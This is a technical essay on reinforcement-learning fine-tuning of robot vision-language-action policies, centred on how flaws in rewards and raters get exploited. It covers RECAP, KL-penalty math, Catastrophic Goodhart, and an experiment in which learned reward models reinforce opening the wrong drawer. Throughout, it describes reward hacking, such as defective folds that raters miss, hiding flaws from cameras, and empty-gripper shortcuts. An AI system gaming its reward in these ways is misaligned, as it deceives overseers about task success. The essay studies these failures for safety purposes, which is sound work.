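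Training favours the defect more strongly the more time it saves and the more failures it avoids. Collar-down folds probably get a higher advantage than collar-up ones because they skip turning the shirt over, which takes time. If both took equally long and failed equally often, they would get the same advantage.

Occasional failures matter a great deal, because a failure costs far more than a few hundred steps. Let $p$ be the share of collar-down shirts that raters fail. The value after the smoothing is then about

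$$V = -0.38 - 0.62\,p.$$

If the starting value stays at −0.40, the advantage is zero when raters catch 2.4% of the defects and −0.047 when they catch 10%. Even inattentive raters would therefore steer the policy away from collar-down folds, as long as the cameras show the collar. The dangerous defects are those that almost always pass because the criteria omit them or nobody can see them.

In Amin and colleagues' experiment with the orange T-shirt, the raters did check the collar. The shirt started flat on the table, in a position that often led the policy trained on demonstrations to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, and quickly. A corrected label can evidently remove a specific recurring error in about 1,200 attempts.

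It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning alone. In the main text of both versions, Amin and colleagues say the policy learned entirely from autonomous rollouts, but the preprint's appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous rollouts for this experiment, along with 280 and 378 episodes with human corrections. If the corrections were part of the training data, operators may have shown the robot the right fold directly.

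### Results on real robots

All experiments used a fixed pair of arms with two-fingered grippers and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The table gives the new data for each task and compares the final policy with the one trained on demonstrations alone.

| Task | Time limit | New data | Result |
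|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 2 rounds of 300 autonomous rollouts | Success above 90% after the first round; throughput up 50% after both |
| Diverse laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 autonomous rollouts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 1 round: 414 autonomous rollouts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success above 90% |
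| Box assembly | 600 s | 2 rounds, each with 600 autonomous rollouts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Orange T-shirt, collar up | 200 s | 2 rounds of 600 rollouts | 97% success |

In the peer-reviewed results, the failure rate on diverse laundry and espresso fell by about half. Amin and colleagues make a stronger claim in the company's announcement, where they write that the espresso success rate more than doubled. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if success more than doubled and ended above 90%, failures must have fallen by a factor of about five or more.

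Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round, then rose in the second, so the theoretical guarantee of improvement didn't hold for every round in practice. The team tested each policy in the setting where it had collected the data, so these results are evidence about practice on a known task, not about performance in new surroundings.

In longer demonstrations, the robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and assembled 59 chocolate-packaging boxes in a factory. These runs show endurance, but without a comparison policy they don't show how much RECAP contributed.

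Amin and colleagues isolated the contribution of autonomous practice. A version trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse on T-shirts and shorts than one that also learned from the robot's own rollouts. The best mix varied by task, but using both kinds of data usually gave the best results.

They also compared tagging with two established methods for improving a policy from advantages, using the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is imitation learning that gives more weight to actions with higher advantages, so poor actions have almost no influence. Its policies had a reasonable success rate but were much slower. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its advantage while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. PPO needed a very tight limit to stay stable, and it barely improved on the starting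 policy.

The comparison favours RECAP, but it covers only one task, and RECAP's developers implemented both alternatives, AWR and PPO. PPO normally learns from fresh rollouts every few updates, which real robots could not supply, so it might do better in a simulator. The result shows that tagging suits large batches of old and mixed data. AWR and PPO had one slight advantage, since some of their training data came from policies that RECAP had already improved.

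### Other ways in for a wrong reward

Even with perfect raters, the per-step penalty favours quick, careless work over slower, careful work whenever both would pass. The effect is small but always in the same direction. On the invented scale used above, half a second of extra care in setting something down lowers the advantage by 0.0025, a sixth of the margin in the sleeve example.

The time limit increases this pressure, because a perfect fold that takes 201 seconds gets the same label as a ruined shirt. Most failures in box assembly happened because the policy ran out of time. Speed was a real goal in the factory, but the value function is trained on the same label whether the policy was too slow or crushed the box.

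Even when every label is correct, errors in the value function can lead to credit being assigned wrongly. Amin and colleagues assume that the current observation contains everything relevant about the situation, and they acknowledge that this isn't generally true. When making espresso, for example, the robot has to press the ground coffee flat before it locks the filter holder into the machine. Once the holder is in place, the cameras can no longer show whether the robot did so, and the value is an average over both cases.

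Suppose a robot has skipped the pressing and the cameras can see the loose grounds. The value is low, because most such rollouts fail. Locking the holder in hides the grounds, and the value rises to the average. Because the calculation looks only one second ahead, the locking movement gets a high advantage, even though the rater will correctly fail the rollout a minute later. The noisier calculation from pretraining, which uses the actual outcome, would give the movement a negative advantage. Nobody has reported this happening in π\*0.6.

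RECAP limits how far a policy can exploit such errors. During each update, the policy trains on a fixed batch of recordings, so it cannot search for situations that the value function overrates. If an update makes such situations more common, they appear in the next batch with fresh labels, which can correct the value function. Fresh comparisons corrected Christiano and colleagues' reward model in a similar way, but RECAP's corrections come only after hundreds of rollouts and work only for errors that the raters can see.

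Human corrections bypass the value function. Amin and colleagues give every action by an operator the positive tag, whatever its estimated advantage. In the preprint, they justify this by assuming that experts always provide good corrections. They are more guarded in the conference version, noting that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour. The robot would learn an operator's bad habits as positive examples, along with good habits that the reward gives no credit for, such as handling cups gently. About half of the new episodes in the espresso task included corrections, so the robot could learn a lot of behaviour that the reward never assessed.

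Corrections may also lead the value function to overrate the situations in which the policy needed rescuing. If an operator rescues a failing rollout and the rater marks it a success, the frames before the takeover get the value targets of a successful attempt. The size of this effect depends on how the team labelled corrected rollouts, but autonomous rollouts counteract it, because the same mistakes lead to failure when no one intervenes.

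### What the measurements could detect

The experiments measured side effects only where the success criteria included them. In the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling coffee counted as a failure, and raters of the box task considered damage. Amin and colleagues report no separate figures for contact force, equipment wear or near-accidents. They also report no specification gaming and describe no experiment designed to find it.

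A rising success rate can't show whether a policy folds better or has found something the raters overlooked, because the reward comes from the same criteria that define success. The overlap is complete for T-shirts and shorts, where the rollouts that measured one policy became training data for the next. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to re-examine the passed rollouts against criteria not used in training.

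Crude gaming of the reward is still unlikely here, because a person judged the finished shirt or box, a factory used the robots' output, and hours of uncut video are public. The collar is a better example of what could slip through, since anyone who looks for the defect can see it but the ordinary success test doesn't check for it.

### After RECAP

The idea has had one small test outside the company, a student project that applied it to an open-source VLA for a humanoid robot. The simulated robot had to bend down and pick up an object. The students collected 500 rollouts, of which 36% succeeded, trained a small value function on them, and gave the positive tag to the 30% of decision points with the highest advantage. The resulting policy succeeded in 30.8% of 500 trials with the positive tag and in 21.5% with the negative one. A policy trained on the same rollouts without tags succeeded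 in 18.2%.

Since the two tagged results come from the same network, the tag affects behaviour in the intended direction. But the policy that collected the rollouts had succeeded 36% of the time, so the procedure made the robot worse at the task. One likely reason is that the students trained on the rollouts alone, most of them failures, whereas RECAP keeps the demonstrations in the data. Their value function also ranked rollouts by return only weakly, though it could usually separate successes from failures. The project covered one task and one training run, so it supports the tagging mechanism but provides little evidence about the size of the gains that Physical Intelligence reported.

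In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that extracts a compact signal, which it calls an RL token, from a VLA and uses it for fast online reinforcement learning, in which the policy updates while the robot is still practising. The company says a few hours of data are enough to improve throughput on precise tasks. Amin and colleagues had listed online training as a direction for future work. Online training also shortens the time between a policy first exploiting a flaw in the reward and the update that reinforces that behaviour.

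The other direction is a single model for all tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a model of about 5 billion parameters on demonstrations, human videos and autonomous rollouts, including failures and data from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. As in RECAP, each recording comes with a description of how well the robot did, but in more detail. The description gives the length of the episode to the nearest 500 steps. People add a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark segments that contain a mistake, such as a missed grasp or the wrong sub-task. At run time, the operator can ask for high speed, high quality and no mistakes.

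These labels record separately what RECAP's reward combines. A fast, careless fold can have a high speed and a quality score of 2, whereas RECAP would give it a single success label and a good return. The model can also learn that a movement was a mistake in a rollout that ended well, without relying on a value function to detect it. The labels still depend on what the annotators look for, and a coarse label on a segment can miss a brief error.

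In its announcement of *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims that the model matches the success rates of the separate RECAP policies for laundry, espresso and boxes, with equal or sometimes higher throughput. The company made the comparison itself, on its own robots. It attributes the result to distillation, in which the new model learned from recordings generated during RECAP training. If a RECAP policy had learned to exploit a gap in the raters' criteria, those recordings would contain the behaviour, and only a low quality score or a mistake mark would keep the new model from learning it as a good way to do the task.

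## How hard each update rule pushes, and what the action prior holds back

How much a flaw in the reward affects the robot's behaviour depends on the update rule, the procedure that uses rewards to change the policy. RECAP's tagging is one such rule. Rules differ in how strongly they favour high-scoring behaviour and how closely they keep the new policy to a reference policy, the one the update starts from. In a VLA, the reference policy's action prior is the range and frequency of movements the model produces before reinforcement learning. One formula approximates many of these rules and shows what the action prior can and cannot prevent.

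### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a policy can produce several behaviours $x$. The reference policy produces each with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and the reward gives it a score $r(x)$. The update looks for new probabilities $\pi(x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy makes behaviour more likely that the reference policy rarely produces. It is measured in nats, and $\beta$ is the reward subtracted for each nat. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started.

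At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another cannot raise the total. The gain from adding probability must therefore equal the same constant $c$ for every behaviour:

$$r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\beta=c.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The same form holds for single actions, with the advantage in place of the reward, as Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*.

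An invented example shows the effect of $\beta$. A policy folds a shirt correctly, with the collar up, in 50% of rollouts, folds it with the collar down in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. The raters overlook the collar. A correct fold earns 1, a failure 0, and a collar-down fold 1.2 because it is quicker.

| | Collar up | Collar down | Failed | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
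| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 71.1% | 21.2% | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| $\beta$ = 0.2 | 64.6% | 35.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

The recorded success rate rises at every step, but the share of properly folded shirts rises and then collapses. At $\beta$ = 0.5 the robot has improved, even though the rate of defective folds has doubled. If both folds earned the same reward, proper folds would outnumber defective ones by five to one at every $\beta$, so the collapse comes entirely from the extra 0.2 in reward that the defective fold earns.

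### Rare exploits and common errors

Reweighting can't produce a behaviour $x$ if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is zero, whatever the reward, and it adds little probability to one that is extremely rare under the reference policy. Suppose that in one rollout in a million the robot drops the shirt behind the table and the raters, seeing a clear table, give it 1.2. At $\beta$ = 0.2 the frequency rises to about 3.5 in a million. Even at $\beta$ = 0.05 it only reaches about nine in a million, because the collar-down fold earns the same reward, starts out far more common, and so takes nearly all the probability.

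The action prior is much better at blocking new exploits than errors the model already makes. The 2017 robots started from random movements and could drift into tricks that a VLA trained on thousands of demonstrations seldom tries. But such a VLA sometimes picks up the wrong cup, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment with RoboReward, training reinforced the wrong-object grasps that π0 already made.

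The protection weakens when training runs for many rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, $K$ rounds multiply the original probability by $e^{Kr/\beta}$, the same as a single round with the penalty $\beta/K$. In the shirt example at $\beta$ = 0.5, each round multiplies the ratio of collar-down to collar-up folds by about 1.5. The ratio starts at one to five, and by the fifth round the defective collar-down folds are in the majority.

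The formula also treats each behaviour as a unit, but a VLA generates a rollout one chunk at a time, so ordinary movements can combine into a rollout that no demonstrator performed. A neural network does not store a separate probability for each movement, so training it on one grasp can change how it moves elsewhere.

### Weighting and tagging recorded actions

Advantage-weighted regression follows the formula most directly, because it weights each recorded action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) used it in *PF-RL* to fine-tune π0.5, a successor to π0, on real two-armed robots. They chose this update, which they describe as conservative, because practice on a real robot is expensive. The policy still trains only on recorded movements, so new movements have to come from variation in the robot's practice or from the network's generalisation.

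Qing and colleagues compute the advantage from a learned measure of progress. A small network maps the VLA's internal activations for the current image and for a goal image to two points, and the value is higher the closer the points are. A failed rollout has no image of the finished task, so during online training they compare it with a running average of the end points of successful rollouts. If the success test passes a defective result, that result enters the average and shifts the goal for later rollouts.

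Frans and colleagues show that the exponential can be replaced by any non-negative function $f(A)$ that never decreases as the advantage $A$ grows. Multiplying the reference policy by such a function gives a policy at least as good as the reference under the same reward. Their method, CFGRL, uses a function that is 1 if the advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to generate actions with and without this value as an input, much as RECAP's does with its tag.

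A yes-or-no mark limits the damage from a single bad estimate. By Bayes' rule, an action's probability can rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid \text{positive})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\le\frac{1}{P(\text{positive})}.$$

If an update rule only marks actions as pass or fail, and 40% of the actions in some situation pass, none can become more than 2.5 times as likely. An action whose value is greatly overestimated gets the same mark as one that barely passes. Under exponential weighting with $\beta$ = 0.2, by contrast, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by 148.

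CFGRL can also amplify the mark's effect, as RECAP can with its tag. While the network turns noise into a movement, it computes one direction without the mark, $v_{\varnothing}$, and one with it, $v_{+}$, and follows

$$v=(1-w)\,v_{\varnothing}+w\,v_{+}.$$

A guidance weight $w$ of 1 gives the plain marked policy, and a higher weight extrapolates beyond it. In theory, $w$ makes no difference with a yes-or-no mark, because 0 and 1 raised to any positive power stay the same. Frans and colleagues found that it does change performance in practice, so the network isn't sampling exactly from the reweighted distribution. Extrapolation can produce movements that nobody recorded, which is presumably why Amin and colleagues saw overly aggressive motion at high weights.

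Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation, and their theory assumes correct advantages and exact sampling. On one manipulation benchmark it succeeded in 50.0% of trials, compared with 15.6% for weighted regression with the same type of network. On a maze task, weighted regression did better, with 98.3% compared with 75.0% for CFGRL.

CFGRL learns from a fixed set of recordings. *CFG-Policy* (2026) instead combines one policy for exploring with another for exploiting what already works, and trains one of them through new interaction so that the robot can go beyond its pretrained behaviour. This would help with tasks the demonstrations cover badly, but it would also remove some of the protection that the action prior gives.

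### Online training of the whole model

PPO and a related algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), change the VLA itself while it practises, usually in a simulator. Both compare the new policy with the one that has just collected the rollouts. For each action they compute the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

and maximise the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the algorithm has nothing to gain from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update.

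PPO's clip limits how far each update moves the policy from its immediate predecessor, but ten updates at the limit still multiply an action's probability by more than six. The objective has no term that compares the policy with the pretrained model. Early on, the action prior determines what the robot tries, but its influence fades as training continues.

PPO gets its advantages from a value function. GRPO runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares their rewards:

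$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

In GRPO, a successful rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only success in a group of eight, and about 0.38 if seven of the eight succeed. GRPO therefore pushes hardest on behaviour that succeeds when almost every other rollout fails, which could be a genuine solution to a hard task or a rare loophole in the success test. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

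In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University, the company Infinigence AI and other institutions built a common framework for both algorithms. They mainly trained OpenVLA, an open-source model that outputs movements as discrete codes, and a variant that outputs whole chunks of movements. Discrete codes directly give the action probabilities that both algorithms need. They credit another system, πRL, with first applying this type of training to flow-matching models.

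In a simulated pot-lifting task, GRPO raised success from 3.1% to 70.3% on 128 starting positions not used in training. If success earns 1 and failure 0, a single reweighting would need $\beta$ of about 0.23 to do the same. If an unwanted behaviour had also occurred in 3.1% of rollouts and had also earned a reward of 1, that reweighting would have brought success and the unwanted behaviour to about 42% each.

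The reward in these runs counts a rollout as successful if it reaches the goal state at least once. Zang and colleagues offer a setting that excludes everything the robot does after that, and they found it helpful in one GRPO benchmark. Under that setting, a policy that lifts the pot and then drops it earns the same reward as one that keeps holding it.

They also tried one policy on a real robot, in a drawer-closing task. The model trained only on demonstrations and the model with additional reinforcement learning in simulation each succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The demonstration-only model sometimes rotated the gripper before pushing, a habit copied from the human operators, or barely moved. The other model pushed the drawer shut directly. Ten attempts is a small sample, but in this test reinforcement learning removed a demonstrated habit that earned no reward. It would also remove a careful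 habit, such as slowing down before contact, if that habit earned no reward.

### A small network that edits and selects

Training a model with billions of parameters while a real robot waits is slow. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) therefore does most of the reinforcement learning in two small networks, an edit network and a Q-function. At each decision, π0.5 proposes eight action chunks, and the edit network makes a slightly corrected copy of each, giving 16 candidates including the originals. The Q-function predicts the return from taking each candidate in the current situation, and the method selects the one with the highest prediction. The VLA continues to train with its ordinary imitation loss.

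Two limits keep the robot's actions close to those the VLA proposes. Each correction has a maximum size, from 0.05 for plugging in a string of lights to 0.2 for flipping a toy egg. Picking the best of eight proposals can make any action at most eight times as likely as it was under the VLA at that decision. But both limits are relative to the current VLA, which changes during training. When Dong and colleagues froze the VLA, the system didn't reach a perfect score with the same amount of practice, so updating it matters.

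EXPO-FT can gain new behaviour from its action edits, from retraining the VLA, and from an operator, who can take over at any time. DSRL only chooses the VLA's starting noise, so it has none of these sources. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on four tasks, DSRL averaged 19 successes in 30 trials, about the same as the 18.8 of the policy trained on demonstrations alone, while EXPO-FT succeeded in all 30 trials on each task. EXPO-FT also succeeded in every trial across the full set of eight tasks, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data.

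These results don't show that the action prior stops a policy from exploiting flaws in its reward. When Dong and colleagues repeated the training from a VLA with random weights, the policy still reached 30 out of 30, only more slowly. The tasks are short, and the team had recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations of each, so in this setting a few demonstrations, corrections and a reward may provide most of what the large model's pretraining would.

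Their reward program for picking up a cube records success when the gripper rises above a certain height while partly closed, which suggests it is holding something. The program doesn't check for a cube, much as Popov and colleagues' rule inferred a grasp from the height of a brick, so a policy could in principle collect the reward by raising a half-closed, empty gripper. However, a person judged the final trials and counted 30 cubes lifted in 30 attempts. Even with only ten demonstrations and a wide range of cube positions, the real grasp was evidently easier to learn than this shortcut.

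Selecting the highest predicted return favours whichever candidate the Q-function overrates most. The Q-function trains by temporal-difference learning, which can spread an overestimate from one situation to those before it. To counter this, Dong and colleagues train ten Q-networks, draw two at random for each training target and use the lower prediction.

### Simulation with an anchor in real data

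Practice in a simulator is cheap, but a policy can adapt to the simulator's appearance and physics and then fail on a real robot. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, add a supervised term to counter this. Their method, RL-Co, first trains a VLA by imitation on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task mixed with 1,000 simulated ones. It then runs reinforcement learning in simulation with the loss

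$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{imitation}}(\text{real demonstrations}).$$

On four real tabletop tasks, π0.5 averaged 26.7% success with real demonstrations alone, 45.9% with the mixed demonstrations, and 66.1% after RL-Co. The figures for OpenVLA were 9.1%, 40.0%, and 64.0%.

In a pick-and-place test, removing the supervised term from the second stage substantially lowered real-world success. With real data removed from both stages, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of attempts. Shi and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a policy that had not been trained on the simulated demonstrations. It learned almost nothing in more than three million simulator steps, as the formula predicts when the reference policy hardly ever succeeds.

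A KL penalty rises sharply when the policy does things the reference policy never does, while the supervised imitation loss rises when the policy stops doing what the demonstrators did, and only in the situations they recorded. If the policy shifts 10% of its probability in such a situation to an entirely new movement, the KL penalty is infinite, but the imitation loss rises by only $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105 nats. In a situation that no demonstration covers, the imitation loss doesn't rise at all.

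RL-Co can preserve a policy's ability to operate a real robot while the policy learns unintended behaviour in the simulator. Whether that behaviour appears in reality depends on how closely the real scene resembles the demonstrations. The supervised term protects against forgetting, but it was not designed to detect a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly.

These experiments also show that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has spread well beyond Physical Intelligence. In 2026, Dong and colleagues at Stanford, and Qing and colleagues at Zhejiang University, ACE Robotics and elsewhere, used rewards to update policies on real robots. Shi and colleagues and Zang and colleagues, two overlapping groups centred on Tsinghua, did the reinforcement learning in simulation and tested the resulting policies on real arms.

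### When staying close is not enough

A common defence of learned rewards combines two assurances: the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's rollouts, and the update stays near that policy. There is a simple case in which this works. If the update makes no rollout more than $M$ times as likely as before, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat r-r|\big]\le M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[|\hat r-r|\big],$$

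where $\hat r$ is the reward the model gives and $r$ the reward the rollout deserves. An average error of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.025 if $M$ is 2.5.

Update rules limit single decisions, but $M$ refers to whole rollouts. A limit of 2.5 at each of 12 decisions allows, in the worst case, a factor of about 60,000 over the rollout, so the limit on each decision guarantees very little about the rollout as a whole.

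The regret that a small average error can cause depends on $\beta$, where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. Suppose the collar-down fold in the shirt example occurs in only one rollout in 1,000, so that the average error is 0.0012. At $\beta$ = 0.2, the optimal policy folds fewer than 1% of shirts with the collar down, but when $\beta$ is below about 0.032, it folds more shirts with the collar down than up.

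Optimising a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour can break that correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines this as reward hacking if the new policy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. By this definition, the shirt policy at $\beta$ = 0.05 is hacking, since proper folds fell from 50% to 8.4%, but the policy at $\beta$ = 0.2 is not, although its defect rate more than tripled. A test for an overall decline would miss the second case, which is the more likely one for a VLA that starts from a mediocre success rate.

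*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. A penalty on actions alone can miss large changes in behaviour. If a robot reaches for the left cup instead of the right, most of its later movements may be ordinary for their situation, yet it spends the rest of the rollout handling the wrong cup. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), describes the regularised objective as a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, with a stronger pull towards the reference policy when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward. To use it, a robotics team would need to estimate that correlation by having people carefully check a sample of rollouts.

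Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not always stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. If $X$ has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true utility is no better than before.

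A small calculation shows why. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. For $t$ = 1,000,000, that is one rollout in a trillion. A new policy that exceeds $t$ in one rollout in 100,000 gains at least 10 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015 nats because it behaves as before in the other 99,999. With a larger $t$, the same gain requires even less KL divergence. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require close to 10 nats however large $t$ was.

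The theorem for policies assumes that an action always has the same effect and that the return depends only on the final state. Kwa and colleagues had chatbots in mind, where adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text. The assumptions fit robots less well, because grippers slip and a penalty for each step makes the return depend on the route taken.

The heavy tail matters more, but the usual robot rewards don't have one. Success labels, RoboReward's scores, Robometer's progress values, and Li and colleagues' reward for predicted video all have a fixed maximum, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The risk returns when a developer builds a reward from unbounded quantities, such as speed or contact force, and a simulator glitch produces an enormous value.

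Kwa and colleagues' more reassuring theorem does not transfer to robots either. Under that theorem, relaxing the KL penalty with light-tailed error leads to ever higher true utility, but only if error and utility are independent and utility has no upper limit. Utility in a task like folding a shirt does have a limit, because the shirt can't be better than properly folded. Errors in a robot's reward also depend on what the robot does, as they did when RoboReward accepted the wrong object. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice for language models too.

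Bounding rewards doesn't solve the ordinary problem in the shirt table, where a common error with a slightly higher reward comes to dominate. It also doesn't bound a network's predictions of return. RECAP's fixed bins keep its value function within range, but a Q-network without such bins can predict a return higher than any rollout could earn, and a rule that picks the action with the highest prediction will act on that overestimate.

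## An experiment in which success and wrong-object failures rise together

Liang and colleagues found that training with RoboReward reinforced wrong-object failures, while the policy trained with their own model, Robometer, learned not to move the wrong object. In *CRITICHACK*, an October 2026 preprint, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot policies against both models and measured outcomes from the simulator's true state. On a drawer-opening task, wrong-object failures and the success rate both rose with each model.

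### The set-up

In the drawer task, the robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It is told to open the middle drawer, and a rollout succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the rollout counts as a wrong-object failure. Luo and colleagues class every remaining failure as "other", and in most of these the robot makes little progress.

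The experiments use diffusion policies rather than VLAs. Each policy is a network that generates chunks of movement from random noise, much as π0's action expert does, but it handles a single task and takes no instruction. The starting policy for the main experiment had learned from demonstrations alone. Luo and colleagues tried it on twelve drawer layouts and chose one where it succeeded in three of eight attempts, which left room for improvement.

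They then fine-tuned all 252 million parameters of the movement-generating network with PPO. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, 5,040 in all, and the policy received one reward at the end of each rollout. Robometer received eight frames of video and the instruction, and its reward was the estimated probability that the task was complete in the last frame. Luo and colleagues rescaled RoboReward-8B's 1-to-5 score to a 0-to-1 range. As a control, they trained policies on a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm.

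After training, they ran each policy from the same 512 random starting conditions and classified the rollouts from the drawers' positions, without using the reward models. This differs from evaluations such as RECAP's T-shirt task, in which one judge supplies both the reward and the success rate.

### What training changed

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues also used a second starting policy on a different drawer layout. This policy had already been trained against RoboReward-8B and on data weighted by Robometer's scores, and it began at 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over the training runs.

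| Starting policy | Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Demonstrations only | Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Demonstrations only | Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Earlier training on learned rewards | Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
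| Earlier training on learned rewards | Ground truth, paid at each step | 3 | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about three to five points on either side, so the small changes under the ground-truth rewards are compatible with no change. The difference between the rewards is much clearer. Compared with the policy trained on demonstrations, each of the five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while none of the five ground-truth runs raised them by more than 4.1. Luo and colleagues found the same separation in three more runs per reward on a second machine. Since the task, layout and algorithm were identical, the reward must have caused the difference.

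Even the rise in success overstates what the policy learned. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure only if the task fails, so rollouts in which the robot opens both drawers count as successes. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, of which 5.1 came from rollouts that also opened the upper drawer and only 4.8 from clean successes. With the ground-truth reward, clean successes accounted for 10.8 of the 14.5 points.

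Luo and colleagues also compared each starting condition before and after training, using the five Robometer runs from the second starting policy. Across 2,560 such pairs, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. Both increases therefore came mostly from attempts that had achieved little before training and opened a drawer afterward, and Robometer rewarded opening either drawer.

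The results hold for any threshold from 5 to 40 mm, not just 20 mm. Robometer's policies also didn't drift unusually far from the starting policy. Their KL divergence from it averaged 2.46 nats per decision, compared with 2.33 for the ground-truth policies, so this distance would not have revealed which reward a policy was trained with.

### Robometer's own recipe

Luo and colleagues may have used Robometer in a way its developers did not intend, so they also trained three policies on the return from Liang and colleagues' recipe for online training. The recipe subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the rollout when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. As the table shows, wrong-object failures rose about as much as before, and success rose less.

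To see why, they applied the recipe's success test to 4,464 drawer rollouts from a separate set of experiments, described below. The test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and 2% of other failures. On average, it fired at step 236 of 300 for the wrong drawer and at step 295 for successes. Because each step carries a penalty, an early false success earns a higher return than a late real one.

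In Luo and colleagues' training runs, the test affected only the calculated return, and the robot kept moving for the full 300 steps. On a real robot that follows the recipe, the rollout would end as soon as the test fired, as happened with RoboReward's false positives.

### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a common research arm, in front of a full-scale replica of the simulated cabinet. They did no further training on the robot. They interleaved trials of the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three ground-truth policies in random order, with 120 trials per condition.

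| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After Robometer training | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After ground-truth training | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After Robometer training, the arm failed by opening the wrong drawer more often than it opened the right one. Wrong-object failures differed by 14.2 points between the two trained conditions, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial, which makes it more credible than one picked afterwards. The rise in success under Robometer is less certain, because 120 trials are too few to distinguish a gain of 6.7 points from chance. In an earlier test of single policies trained from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures also rose, from 22.5% to 37.5%, but 40 trials per policy were too few to be conclusive.

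### Why the reward model looks accurate

Before training on a learned reward, a developer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Robometer had a seemingly good AUROC of .850 on the starting policy's 512 rollouts, but when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was .539, barely better than guessing.

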